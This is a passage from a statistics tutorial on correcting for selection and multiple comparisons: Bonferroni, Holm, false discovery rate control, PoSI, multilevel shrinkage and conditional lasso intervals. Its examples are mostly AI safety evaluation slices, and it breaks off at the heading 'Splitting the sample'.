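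Neufeld and colleagues simulated how selection affects ordinary 90% confidence intervals. Their main case has 100 candidates, each estimated with a standard error of 1. Ninety-nine have a true value of 0, and the other has a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong). They also simulated two searches in which an algorithm chooses the groups. A *regression tree* splits 200 observations in two at a cutoff on one of 20 variables, and the interval is for the mean of the higher-scoring part. A *clustering* algorithm sorts 200 observations into two groups by similarity, and the interval is for the difference between the groups on one variable. The table gives the share of 2,000 datasets in which the interval contained the true value it was meant to cover.

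| Selected quantity | No signal | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 estimates | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Higher part of a regression tree | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Difference between two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

The 0.85% can be checked by hand. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. With no signal, it therefore contains zero only if the largest of the 100 errors is below 1.645 standard errors. The probability that all 100 are below that limit is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

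With a medium signal, the real effect is selected about 83% of the time. Otherwise, the selected candidate has a true value of zero and a large error, and the ordinary interval almost always misses the true value. When the real effect is selected, its interval covers the true value slightly more than 90% of the time, because selection excludes some of the datasets in which the estimate was far too low. Overall coverage is 77.9%.

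When the signal is strong, the rule "report the largest" picks the candidate with the real effect in practically every dataset, as if the analyst had named it beforehand. Conditioning on its selection therefore excludes almost no datasets. Neufeld and colleagues describe a general pattern in which ignoring selection does the most harm when the signal behind the choice is weak. Gelman and Loken make the same point about forking paths, which they don't consider a huge problem when real differences are large and measurements precise. If a model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests in one slice and about 2% everywhere else, with a few hundred requests in each slice, the ordinary interval for the worst slice is adequate. Corrections matter when the harmful-answer rate in the worst slice is only slightly higher than in the next few.

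### Two guarantees for a selected quantity

For a quantity fixed in advance, 95% coverage has one meaning. For a selected quantity, it can have two. Let S(Y) be the candidate that the data Y select, θ_S(Y) the true value of that candidate, and CI(Y) the interval that the analyst reports for it. An interval has *unconditional coverage* at level 1 − α if

Pr(θ_S(Y) ∈ CI(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

Both the interval and its target can change from one dataset to the next, and the probability is an average over all the selections that could have occurred. An interval has *conditional coverage* if, for every candidate k that the data could select,

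Pr(θ_S(Y) ∈ CI(Y) | S(Y) = k) ≥ 1 − α

In a conditional guarantee, the probability covers only those datasets that lead to the same selection. This is stronger than a guarantee of overall coverage, which is the average of the conditional coverages, weighted by how often each candidate is selected. If every conditional coverage is at least 95%, the average is too, but an average of 95% can include a candidate with low coverage.

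Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with one candidate whose true value is 4 and others whose true value is zero, again with a standard error of 1. They compare ordinary 90% intervals with *Bonferroni* intervals, which are wide enough to have at least a 90% probability of all being correct at once.

| Datasets counted | Bonferroni | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The true winner is selected | 100% | 93.6% |
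| Another candidate is selected | 81.1% | 0% |

The Bonferroni interval easily meets the unconditional guarantee but fails the conditional one, because its coverage drops to 81.1% when the wrong candidate wins. The percentages imply that the wrong candidate wins in only about 9% of datasets, so average coverage stays high. A candidate with a true value of zero can beat one with a true value of 4 only if its error is very large, sometimes too large even for the wider interval to cover.

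### Which guarantee to demand

Neufeld and colleagues want the conditional guarantee. They argue that with a Bonferroni interval, "when we are wrong", "we are wrong twice". They imagine a government that tries several programmes and adopts the one with the best result. If that programme is not really the best one, the government has already made one mistake, and with a Bonferroni interval it is also more likely to be misled about how well the programme works.

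Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates beyond ±1. The usual cutoff of 1.96 then rejects about 16% of the true null hypotheses they test. As with Freedman's screened variables, a higher cutoff, here 2.41, restores the 5% rate. If every research group adjusted for its own selection in this way, the 5% rate would hold across the discipline. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) notes that controlling the family-wise error rate does not guarantee this.

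Dzemski and colleagues object to averaging across selections because different selections lead to different papers, with different questions and readers. Someone reading about Thai gains little from an interval that would have been accurate in a paper about Swahili. They also note that intervals widened equally on both sides, such as Bonferroni intervals, allow for uncertainty but stay centered on the exaggerated estimate. A conditional analysis can supply a corrected estimate that, given the selection, is equally likely to be too high or too low.

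The case against the conditional guarantee is mostly about power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Goeman and Solari (2022) note in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that any test that controls its error rate conditionally also controls it unconditionally, so an analyst who needs only the weaker guarantee can always reject at least as many hypotheses. They simulated 100 hypotheses, of which between none and ten were real effects of three standard errors, and compared two tests that can reject only the winner, the hypothesis with the smallest p-value. The conditional test rejects the winner if its p-value divided by the second smallest is at most 0.05, and the unconditional test rejects it if its p-value is at most about 0.0005. The unconditional test rejected the winner more often in every scenario, and the conditional test could lose power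 as the number of real effects grew.

The reason is that two real effects tend to produce two small p-values. If they are 0.0001 and 0.0002, their ratio is 0.5 and the conditional test does not reject, although either p-value would pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. This is awkward for safety work, because a model that has become dangerous in two languages could give weaker evidence about the worse of them than a model that has become dangerous in only one. But if all the other p-values are close to 1, the conditional test rejects a winner whose p-value is about 0.05, while the unconditional test still requires 0.0005. Dzemski and colleagues also found cases in real data where conditional intervals were narrower than intervals built to all be correct at once.

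Neufeld and colleagues accept that there is room for disagreement and that conditioning can sometimes remove almost all power. When the winner is barely ahead, selecting it uses most of the information in its estimate, which leaves little for measuring it. They cite a proof that one common type of conditional interval has infinite expected width.

Many Bayesians, who combine the data with a prior probability for each possible effect, reject both guarantees. As García Rasines and Young (2025) explain in *Sampling models for selective inference*, these Bayesians hold that conclusions from the data in hand should not change just because other data might have raised another question. Some statisticians have recently challenged that view. Under it, the prior has to correct for selection. Gelman and Loken describe a precognition experiment in which students guessed the position of hidden pictures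 correctly 53.1% of the time. With a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, this result gives a probability of over 99% that the students did better than chance. Gelman and Loken consider such a prior inappropriate, given how often earlier experiments of this kind had failed.

### One flagged slice in a safety report

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tests 20 languages, each with a known old rate of 10% harmful answers, and reports that Thai had the largest rise, at 2.33 percentage points. The standard error is 1 percentage point for every language. The table gives three 95% intervals for the true rise in Thai, depending on how close the second-worst language came. The conditional interval treats the Thai estimate as a draw from a normal distribution that had to exceed the estimate for the second-worst language.

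| Interval | Runner-up rose 1.4 points | Runner-up rose 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 to 4.3 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| Bonferroni | −0.7 to 5.4 | −0.7 to 5.4 |
| Conditional | −1.9 to 4.3 | −26 to 3.5 |

Only the ordinary interval suggests that Thai has become worse. When the runner-up is close, the conditional interval includes a fall of 26 points, though the rate could fall by at most 10. The interval therefore gives no information about how much safer Thai might have become, but it still limits how much worse it could be.

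If the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times, the Bonferroni interval for whichever language came out worst would be right at least 95% of the time. Only the conditional interval guarantees that rate among the repetitions in which Thai came out worst. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer's evaluation procedure can reasonably settle for the Bonferroni guarantee, but a team about to spend a month retraining the model on Thai has more use for the conditional one, provided that the interval is narrow enough to act on.

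The difference is greatest when developers publish only alarms. Suppose a developer checks 112 independent slices, none of which has changed, and reports a slice only if its Bonferroni interval excludes zero. Just under 5% of such evaluations lead to a report, which is within the procedure's guarantee. But every published interval is wrong, because the true change is zero. García Rasines and Young explain that with conditional intervals, the stated rate applies to the intervals the analyst reports. That holds here only if the calculation includes the developer's publication rule.

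The developer therefore has to know its own selection rule and follow it. García Rasines and Young call the problem ill-posed when the rule is completely unknown. An evaluator who scrolled through charts until something looked worrying may not be able to write down the rule they used. Bonferroni intervals remain valid under any selection rule, as long as the correction counts every slice the evaluator might have reported.

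## Correcting for every comparison that could have been reported

With methods such as Bonferroni intervals, the analyst lists every comparison they might have reported and corrects for all of them by holding each to a stricter standard, whichever one they go on to report.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction for m tests rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at or below α/m. For 112 slices and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00045.

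To prove that the Bonferroni correction works, suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Each produces a false positive with probability at most α/m, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which is at most α. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give this argument in *Dealing with multiple testing*. It does not assume that the tests are independent, and correlation between them only makes the correction stricter than it needs to be. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) are therefore mistaken when they write, in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, that the correction implicitly assumes independence.

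Holm's procedure is a stepwise version, which the talk *Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021) sets out even while arguing against such corrections:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and keep that null hypothesis and all the later ones.

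Holm's thresholds can rise without increasing the error rate. When Holm first rejects a true null hypothesis, every earlier rejection was correct, so none of the m₀ true hypotheses had yet been rejected and the threshold is at most α/m₀. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below α/m₀, which happens with probability at most α. Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, and it needs no extra assumptions. Bonferroni's main remaining advantage is that it translates directly into confidence intervals.

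### Using the correlation between tests

An evaluator's tests are rarely independent. Gelman and colleagues point to a 1993 book by Westfall and Young for corrections that take the correlation into account by reshuffling the data. Suppose an old and a new model have answered the same prompts and a grader has marked every answer as harmful or harmless. If the models behave alike, exchanging their two grades on any prompt changes nothing that matters. The evaluator can therefore proceed as follows:

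1. Compute a test statistic for each slice.
2. Toss a coin for every prompt, and exchange the two models' grades if it lands heads.
3. Recompute all the statistics on the shuffled data and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 10,000 times, and find the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.
5. Report every slice whose original statistic is above that value.

Each exchange moves a prompt's grades in every slice and metric that uses the prompt, so the shuffled data have the same overlaps as the real data. As an extreme example, suppose 100 slices are really 20 distinct ones, each listed five times. Bonferroni requires a z of 3.48, as it would for any 100 tests. The shuffled maxima behave like the largest of 20 statistics, so their cutoff is about 3.02.

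The shuffle has to match how the data arose. If the suite contains ten paraphrases of one request, the evaluator should exchange their grades as a block. The grades on an unaffected slice also have to be interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal average rates.

### The false discovery rate

A family-wise guarantee treats a list with one false positive among fifty findings as a failure. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a more lenient standard in 1995. Let R be the number of hypotheses rejected and V the number rejected wrongly. The *false discovery rate* (FDR), as *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) writes it, is

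FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

This is the expected share of false positives among the findings. The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when there are no findings. If every null hypothesis is true, every finding is a false positive, so the share is 1 when there are any findings and 0 when there are none. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates can differ when some effects are real.

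To keep the FDR at or below a level q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest t for which the t-th smallest of m p-values is at most tq/m. It then rejects the hypotheses with the t smallest p-values.

Pawitan and Sjölander give ten p-values from a real study that compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The Karnofsky index measures how well patients can function. The table shows the thresholds of all three procedures at the 10% level.

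| Characteristic | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky index | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Body weight | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Triceps skin-fold | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.236 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Sedimentation rate | 0.350 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| Albumin | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Creatinine | 0.535 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
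| Bilirubin | 0.662 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 0.823 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Alanine aminotransferase | 0.908 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep only the Karnofsky index, while Benjamini-Hochberg also keeps body weight. At the 5% level, none of the three keeps anything. Benjamini-Hochberg works up from the bottom of the table until a p-value meets its threshold, then keeps that result and every result above it, even those that miss their own thresholds. If the Karnofsky index had a p-value of 0.012, it would miss its threshold of 0.010, but Benjamini-Hochberg would still keep it because body weight would meet its threshold of 0.020.

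The thresholds come from estimating the share of findings that are false positives. If an analyst rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value up to u, the expected number of false positives is at most m × u. For the top two characteristics, that is 10 × 0.013 = 0.13 false positives out of two findings, or 6.5%. For the top three, it is 0.91 out of three, or 30%. Benjamini-Hochberg selects the longest list whose estimated share is at most q.

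Benjamini-Hochberg usually gains only a modest amount of power over Bonferroni when tests are few. Gelman and colleagues looked at an infant health programme run at eight sites. Ordinary 5% tests found an effect at seven of them, Benjamini-Hochberg at six and Bonferroni at five.

Unlike Bonferroni's, Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee doesn't hold under every kind of correlation. It covers independent tests and a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a smaller p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be larger. One-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed estimates qualify. Comparing each slice with the suite's average creates slight negative correlations, which don't meet this condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is enough to keep the guarantee under any dependence. The divisor is 2.9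 for ten tests, 5.3 for 112 and 11.7 for 65,000. With that version, neither of the two findings in the cancer study would survive at 10%.

### Why a favourite loses the guarantee

The FDR is an average over a list, so controlling it does not guarantee that any particular item on the list is a real effect. Suppose a developer trained a new model to refuse more often in 40 of 100 independent slices, and the increases are so clear that their p-values are practically zero. Nothing changed in the other 60 slices. With q = 0.05, the 41st smallest p-value counts as a discovery if it is at or below 41 × 0.05/100 = 0.0205. The probability that at least one of the 60 unchanged slices has a p-value that low is 1 − 0.9795⁶⁰, or 71%.

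The list as a whole is fine, since on average only 3% of its items are false. But everyone expected the 40 improvements, so the developer's report leads with a surprising change in one of the other 60 slices. All such reports are wrong, and about seven in ten evaluations produce one. Under Bonferroni, at least one of the 60 would get through in only 3% of evaluations. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, therefore accepts FDR control for some purposes but not as a general substitute for family-wise control.

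In 2011, Goeman and Solari proposed a more flexible method called "cherry picking". The analyst may choose any group of results after seeing the data, and the method gives a lower bound on how many of them are real. In the cancer study, according to Pawitan and Sjölander, it gives a 95% guarantee that at least one of the top three differences is real, although no single characteristic passes any of the corrections at 5%. This is often enough to justify a follow-up study, but it doesn't support a claim about body weight specifically, because the method doesn't identify which of the three differences is real.

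### Intervals for the results that made the list

In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the same idea to confidence intervals. Their *false coverage-statement rate* is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value, again counted as zero if the analyst reports none. If an analyst selects R out of m parameters and the estimates are independent, building each interval at confidence level 1 − Rq/m keeps this rate at or below q.

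In an example from *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, the analyst selects 932 of 100,000 parameters. Each interval has a nominal level of 99.95% and extends 3.5 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval and about 5.0 for Bonferroni. Of the 932 intervals, 4.6% missed the true value. If the analyst selects only one parameter, the level is 1 − q/m, the same as Bonferroni's, so someone who reports a single slice doesn't get a narrower interval.

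The intervals also agree with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Every hypothesis the procedure rejects has a p-value at or below Rq/m, so the corresponding interval excludes zero.

*Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes that intervals which are all correct at once with 95% probability also satisfy this average criterion, but the reverse does not hold. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) reports that the adjusted intervals cover the highest-ranked parameters too rarely and compensate by covering moderately ranked ones too often. The interval for the most extreme result on the list is therefore the most likely to be wrong.

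One problem is that these intervals, like Bonferroni's, stay centred on an exaggerated estimate. Zhao (2022), in *General ways to improve false coverage rate-adjusted selective confidence intervals*, calls them "uniformly inflated". Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, consider parameters selected because their estimates pass a threshold in one direction. Estimates selected this way mostly err in that direction, so Frostig and Benjamini keep the extra width on the side of more modest values and use roughly the ordinary limit on the other side. This also moves the centre of the interval towards a more modest value.

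### PoSI: every coefficient in every submodel

The analyst in Freedman's example chose a whole regression model, and so could have reported many more comparisons than there were variables. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) worked out a correction for this, known as PoSI, in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*.

They start from the point Banner and Higgs made about averaging, that a coefficient means something different in each model. They illustrate this with a case where younger people may be less likely to buy a gadget overall, yet more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. The coefficient for age therefore changes sign when income is added to the model, and both values are correct because they answer different questions. With p variables there are 2ᵖ − 1 submodels, and each variable appears in 2ᵖ⁻¹ of them, so there are up to p × 2ᵖ⁻¹ different coefficients. For 20 variables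 that is about 10 million.

For variable j in submodel M, let t(j, M) be the error of the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. The *PoSI constant* K is the smallest number for which

Pr(largest |t(j, M)| over all j and M ≤ K) ≥ 1 − α

The analyst then reports each coefficient in the chosen model as

estimate ± K × standard error

The largest |t| in the model the analyst chooses cannot exceed the largest |t| over all models. Berk and colleagues call this inequality a "significant triviality bound". If the largest |t| over all models is at most K, every interval in the chosen model is correct. This holds whether the analyst uses stepwise regression or inspects residual plots, revises the model twice and drops a variable because it would be expensive to measure. Berk and colleagues think real analyses often combine all of these, and that much published work involves more looking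 at the data than its authors report.

One condition is that the standard errors all use a single noise estimate that does not depend on the selection, such as one from the full regression or a separate dataset. This addresses the second error in Freedman's example, because refitting the chosen model can't shrink the noise estimate.

The size of K depends on how the variables are related. If they are uncorrelated, a variable has the same coefficient in every submodel, so the list shrinks to p items and K grows very slowly, like √(2 log p). Correlation between variables makes K larger because each variable then has many different coefficients across the submodels. This is the opposite of the permutation method, where correlation between tests lowered the cutoff. An older correction by Henry Scheffé, which covers every possible weighted sum of the coefficients, gives an upper limit on K that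 grows like √p. The table gives both limits for 95% intervals when the noise level is known.

| Variables | Coefficients in all submodels | K, uncorrelated variables | Scheffé's ceiling | Width relative to an ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 2.57 | 3.33 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| 10 | 5,120 | 2.80 | 4.28 | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 3.02 | 5.60 | 1.5 to 2.9 times |
| 50 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.28 | 8.22 | 1.7 to 4.2 times |

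Berk and colleagues proved that with many variables, the worst case is at most 0.87√p, which is below the ceiling. They also constructed a case that reaches 0.64√p, in which the analyst fixes the variable of interest in advance and chooses only which control variables to include. So an evaluator who tests only the effect of a new model version on harm, but tries many combinations of controls, may need nearly the full correction.

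Any of Freedman's 50 noise variables that survived the first pass would need a t-statistic of at least 3.28, and possibly much more, to count as significant. That threshold would have prevented nearly all of the false findings in his second pass.

Many analysts will find this too strict, since they use one selection method but get intervals wide enough for all of them. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are generally wider than a particular method needs. But choosing the model that contains the most significant coefficient does require the full width, and they consider that method a fair approximation to some real analyses. In *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) proved that intervals valid under every selection rule must all be correct at once at least 95% of the time. If a set of intervals contains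 an error more often than 5% of the time, a rule that selects a wrong interval whenever there is one will also exceed the 5% error rate.

Analysts can reduce K by limiting the search in advance, for example to models with at most three variables. They can also discard variables without looking at the outcome, which requires no extra correction.

K is also hard to compute, because finding it requires searching every submodel, which Berk and colleagues managed for up to about 20 variables. The computing time for Kuchibhotla and colleagues' method grows only in proportion to the number of variables, and the method doesn't require normal errors or a constant noise level. But it gives a joint region for all the coefficients in a model rather than a simple interval for each. Berk and colleagues left models for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is harmful, to later work.

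### Rothman's case against adjusting

All of these methods assume that analysts should adjust for multiple comparisons. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman disagreed in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), a short paper that researchers still cite to defend unadjusted tests.

Rothman's first objection is that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", the idea that chance is the default explanation for everything in the data. Scientists assume the opposite, that nature follows regular laws which observation can uncover. The second objection is that fewer false positives mean more missed effects, so researchers who are too afraid of following a wrong lead will miss important findings. Rothman argues that leaving p-values unadjusted will lead to fewer errors of interpretation when the data are real observations and not random numbers.

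Frane replies that the first objection is mathematically wrong. Bonferroni's guarantee holds whichever null hypotheses are true, as the factor m₀ in the proof shows, so using the correction doesn't require believing that all of them are. Two true null hypotheses are enough to roughly double the family-wise error rate. Frane also argues that the proper remedy for missed effects is a larger sample, and that a non-significant result never obliges anyone to stop investigating.

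Genetics offers some evidence about how Rothman's policy works out. Pawitan and Sjölander write that few of the links researchers reported between diseases and individual candidate genes from the 1980s to the early 2000s held up. When studies began to scan the whole genome, the field adopted a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests. Geneticists accept that this misses many real effects, because they had wasted so much effort on false leads. Pawitan and Sjölander conclude that the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on how many leads there are to follow. Fields with few leads and rare but fundamental discoveries usually don't formally adjust for multiple comparisons.

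Rothman's argument gives AI evaluators good reason to follow up every slice with p < 0.05, including the ones that will turn out to be noise, because missing a danger can do far more harm than losing an afternoon to rerunning a slice on fresh prompts. It doesn't justify publishing the same p-values as findings. The argument is also weaker when the comparisons are among a model's internal features. Most of the 65,000 features in a dictionary probably have nothing to do with deception, so the universal null hypothesis is close to the truth there.

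### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman and colleagues also want to leave p-values unadjusted, but for a different reason. They rarely believe an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. They think a correction should move the estimates, not just widen the intervals.

Their tool is a *multilevel model*, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution. Let yⱼ be the estimate for slice j and s its standard error. If the true effects are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the best estimate of effect j is

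μ + B(yⱼ − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and its standard deviation is s√B. Each estimate moves towards the average, and it moves further when it is noisy or when the slices differ little. The estimates draw together faster than their uncertainty shrinks, so the z statistic for a difference between two slices falls by a factor of √B, and fewer differences look significant.

In the invented example of 20 languages, harmful answers in Thai rose by 2.33 points with a standard error of 1. Suppose the average change, μ, is zero. If the standard deviation of the true changes, τ, is 0.5 points, then B is 0.2, the estimate for Thai drops to 0.5, and its 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.3. If τ is 2 points, the estimate drops only to 1.9, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.6. The analyst estimates μ and τ from all 20 languages, so the data determine how strong the correction is.

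Gelman and colleagues tested this on a simulation based on coaching for a school test in eight schools, which gives 28 pairwise comparisons. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of all the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in only 5% of simulations, and 89% had the right sign. When real differences are large, shrinkage can be less strict than the standard corrections. For example, the model supported more confident comparisons of US states' average mathematics scores than an FDR correction did.

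The result depends on the assumed distribution, and dangerous behaviour may not follow it. Suppose that 111 slices have not changed, one has become worse by 5 points, and every standard error is 1 point. The single bad slice barely raises the estimated spread, so τ² is about 0.22 and B is 0.18. If the estimate for the bad slice is exactly 5, the model shrinks it to 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8 that excludes the true change. The Bonferroni interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink the outlier less, and an analyst who expects rare, severe failures should use one. However, the analyst would need a basis for that expectation other than the ordinary slices.

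Gelman and colleagues acknowledge a case where classical corrections "may not be such a bad idea", because sex ratios hardly vary between groups and the null hypothesis was therefore very nearly true. A survey analysis had found that very attractive parents had a higher proportion of daughters, 52% against 44%, with a p-value of 0.015. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made with the same data, which puts the Bonferroni threshold at 0.0025, and the result does not meet it. They also find little evidence for the effect without a correction, since their Bayesian analysis gives only a 58% probability that it is positive.

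### Knowing what is on the list

Every method here requires a known list of what the analyst could have reported. Bonferroni requires only the length of the list, while the permutation test and Benjamini-Hochberg require the results for everything on it. PoSI lets the analyst choose freely from a set of models fixed in advance, but it doesn't cover an analyst who also tries a different outcome variable. A multilevel model fitted only to the slices that looked bad will estimate the wrong average and the wrong spread.

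Which comparisons belong on the list is partly a matter of choice. Suppose one slice in the Fable 5.1 evaluation had a p-value of 0.0003. It would pass a Bonferroni correction for the 112 slices (threshold 0.00045) but fail one for all 784 comparisons with earlier models (threshold 0.00006). *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists this freedom among nine reasons why real error rates differ from the nominal 5%. In Pawitan and Sjölander's more extreme example, the cancer researchers give another group only the data on the Karnofsky index. That group has run one test and can claim significance with a p-value of 0.007, while the original team, with the same data, cannot claim it at the 5% level. The original team would not have needed a correction either if it had named the index as its main interest before the study.

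Frane answers that drawing the line is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like choosing a sample size, and that an analyst can do it in a principled way beforehand. Readers also need to be able to check it. Gong and Wen corrected for 60 tests of prompt properties, but their results table shows only 50, covering ten of the twelve properties, so a reader can't repeat the correction from it. The 60 tests also exclude their separate analyses of the text's surface features.

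Sometimes it is impossible to list every comparison that could have been reported. An evaluator who reads transcripts until one looks wrong, and only then thinks of a test, could have thought of countless other tests. Frane warns that no meaningful adjustment is possible in that situation, and that correcting for the few tests that were formally run gives a false sense of security.

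## Conditioning on the selection and holding data back

Conditional methods require a description of how the data led the analyst to the reported comparison, but not a list of the possible comparisons. An analyst who can't describe the search can still hold some data out of it and test the comparison on that data, though the test will be weaker.

### A slice that had to pass a cutoff

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an old one on many slices, and reports a slice only if its z-score exceeds 2. One slice scores 2.3. If Z is a standard normal variable, the ordinary one-sided p-value is P(Z > 2.3), or 0.011. But a slice that scored 1.9 would never have reached the reader, so the right comparison is with other unchanged slices that passed the cutoff. About 2.3% of unchanged slices pass, and about 1.1% score above 2.3. Given the selection, the p-value is

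P(Z > 2.3) / P(Z > 2) = 0.0107 / 0.0228 ≈ 0.47

Nearly half of the reported slices with no true change would look at least this bad. The table gives the same calculation for two higher scores, along with 95% intervals for the true change, measured in standard errors.

| z-score | Ordinary p | p given selection | Ordinary interval | Interval given selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.011 | 0.47 | 0.3 to 4.3 | −10.1 to 3.9 |
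| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.059 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.0014 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

A reported slice needs a z-score of about 3.05 to be significant at the 5% level, whether the evaluator looked at 20 slices or 2,000, because the calculation concerns only slices that passed. This cutoff therefore doesn't control the family-wise error rate. Among 112 independent, unchanged slices, at least one would score above 3.05 in about 12% of evaluations.

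### From one cutoff to the lasso

The same reasoning works for much more complicated searches. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, applied it to a popular method for choosing variables in a regression. The *lasso* picks the coefficients that minimise

½ Σ (yᵢ − prediction for i)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. The variables with nonzero coefficients form the selected model. If the explanatory variables are uncorrelated and have length 1, the lasso keeps variable j when the size of its product with the outcome, |xⱼ · y|, exceeds λ, a simple cutoff like the evaluator's. If the variables are correlated, whether one is kept depends on the others. But Lee and colleagues showed that, for a given set of selected variables and coefficient signs, the conditions on the data y are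 still a list of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b.

The method then has four steps:

1. Write down the inequalities for the model and signs that the lasso actually selected.
2. Take the estimate of interest, such as one coefficient in the selected model. It is a weighted sum of the outcomes, η · y. Separate y into a part that is proportional to this estimate and a remainder that is independent of it.
3. Hold the remainder at its observed value. Each inequality now becomes an upper or a lower limit on η · y. Call the tightest limits V⁻ and V⁺.
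4. Treat η · y as a draw from a normal distribution truncated to the range between V⁻ and V⁺.

If the estimate has true mean μ and standard error s, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the truncated variable is at most x is

F(x) = [Φ((x − μ)/s) − Φ((V⁻ − μ)/s)] / [Φ((V⁺ − μ)/s) − Φ((V⁻ − μ)/s)]

At the true μ, this quantity is uniformly distributed among datasets that lead to the same selection, a property the ordinary p-value loses after selection. The 95% interval consists of every μ for which F lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Setting V⁻ to 2 and V⁺ to infinity gives the intervals in the table above.

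Steps 1 and 3 condition on the signs and the remainder as well as the selected model. The intervals are still valid, because coverage within each narrower group of datasets implies coverage overall. The extra conditioning makes the calculation possible but tends to widen the intervals. An analyst can avoid conditioning on the signs by combining the limits for every possible sign pattern, but a model with k variables has 2ᵏ patterns.

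Lee and colleagues also proved that conditional intervals control the false coverage-statement rate. They applied the method to data on diabetes patients, where the lasso selected four of ten explanatory variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost identical to ordinary ones. For a blood measurement called S3, an ordinary test after selection was significant but the conditional test was not. PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide as ordinary ones on the same data.

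The method assumes normal noise with a known variance. When there are more observations than variables, the analyst can estimate the variance from the regression on all the variables, as with PoSI. When there are more variables than observations, as in most searches of a model's internal features, this estimate is unavailable and the variance is harder to estimate.

### Close to the boundary

The interval for the slice that scored 2.3 is wide, from −10.1 to 3.9, because a very low true value rarely produces a score above 2, but when it does, the score is nearly always just above 2. A score of 2.3 therefore can't rule out very low values. Lee and colleagues found the widest intervals in their simulations for noise variables, which tend to be the ones that only just entered the model. This is a problem for evaluators, who are likely to have several slices just past the cutoff and want to know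 which ones to worry about.

The answer also depends heavily on the cutoff. For a slice with a z-score of 3, the conditional p-value is 0.02 if the evaluator reports everything above 1.5, but 0.22 if the cutoff is 2.5. An evaluator who remembers only that the slice "stood out" could defend either number. A lasso user who tried several values of λ and kept the most interesting model has the same problem, because the inequalities for a single λ no longer describe the search.

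Neufeld and colleagues conclude that this method is unlikely to suit ad hoc, unrecorded exploration. Even when a search is fully recorded, statisticians have to work out the selection event separately for each kind of search. They have done so for regression trees, some kinds of clustering, principal components and several forms of stepwise regression.

### Splitting the sample

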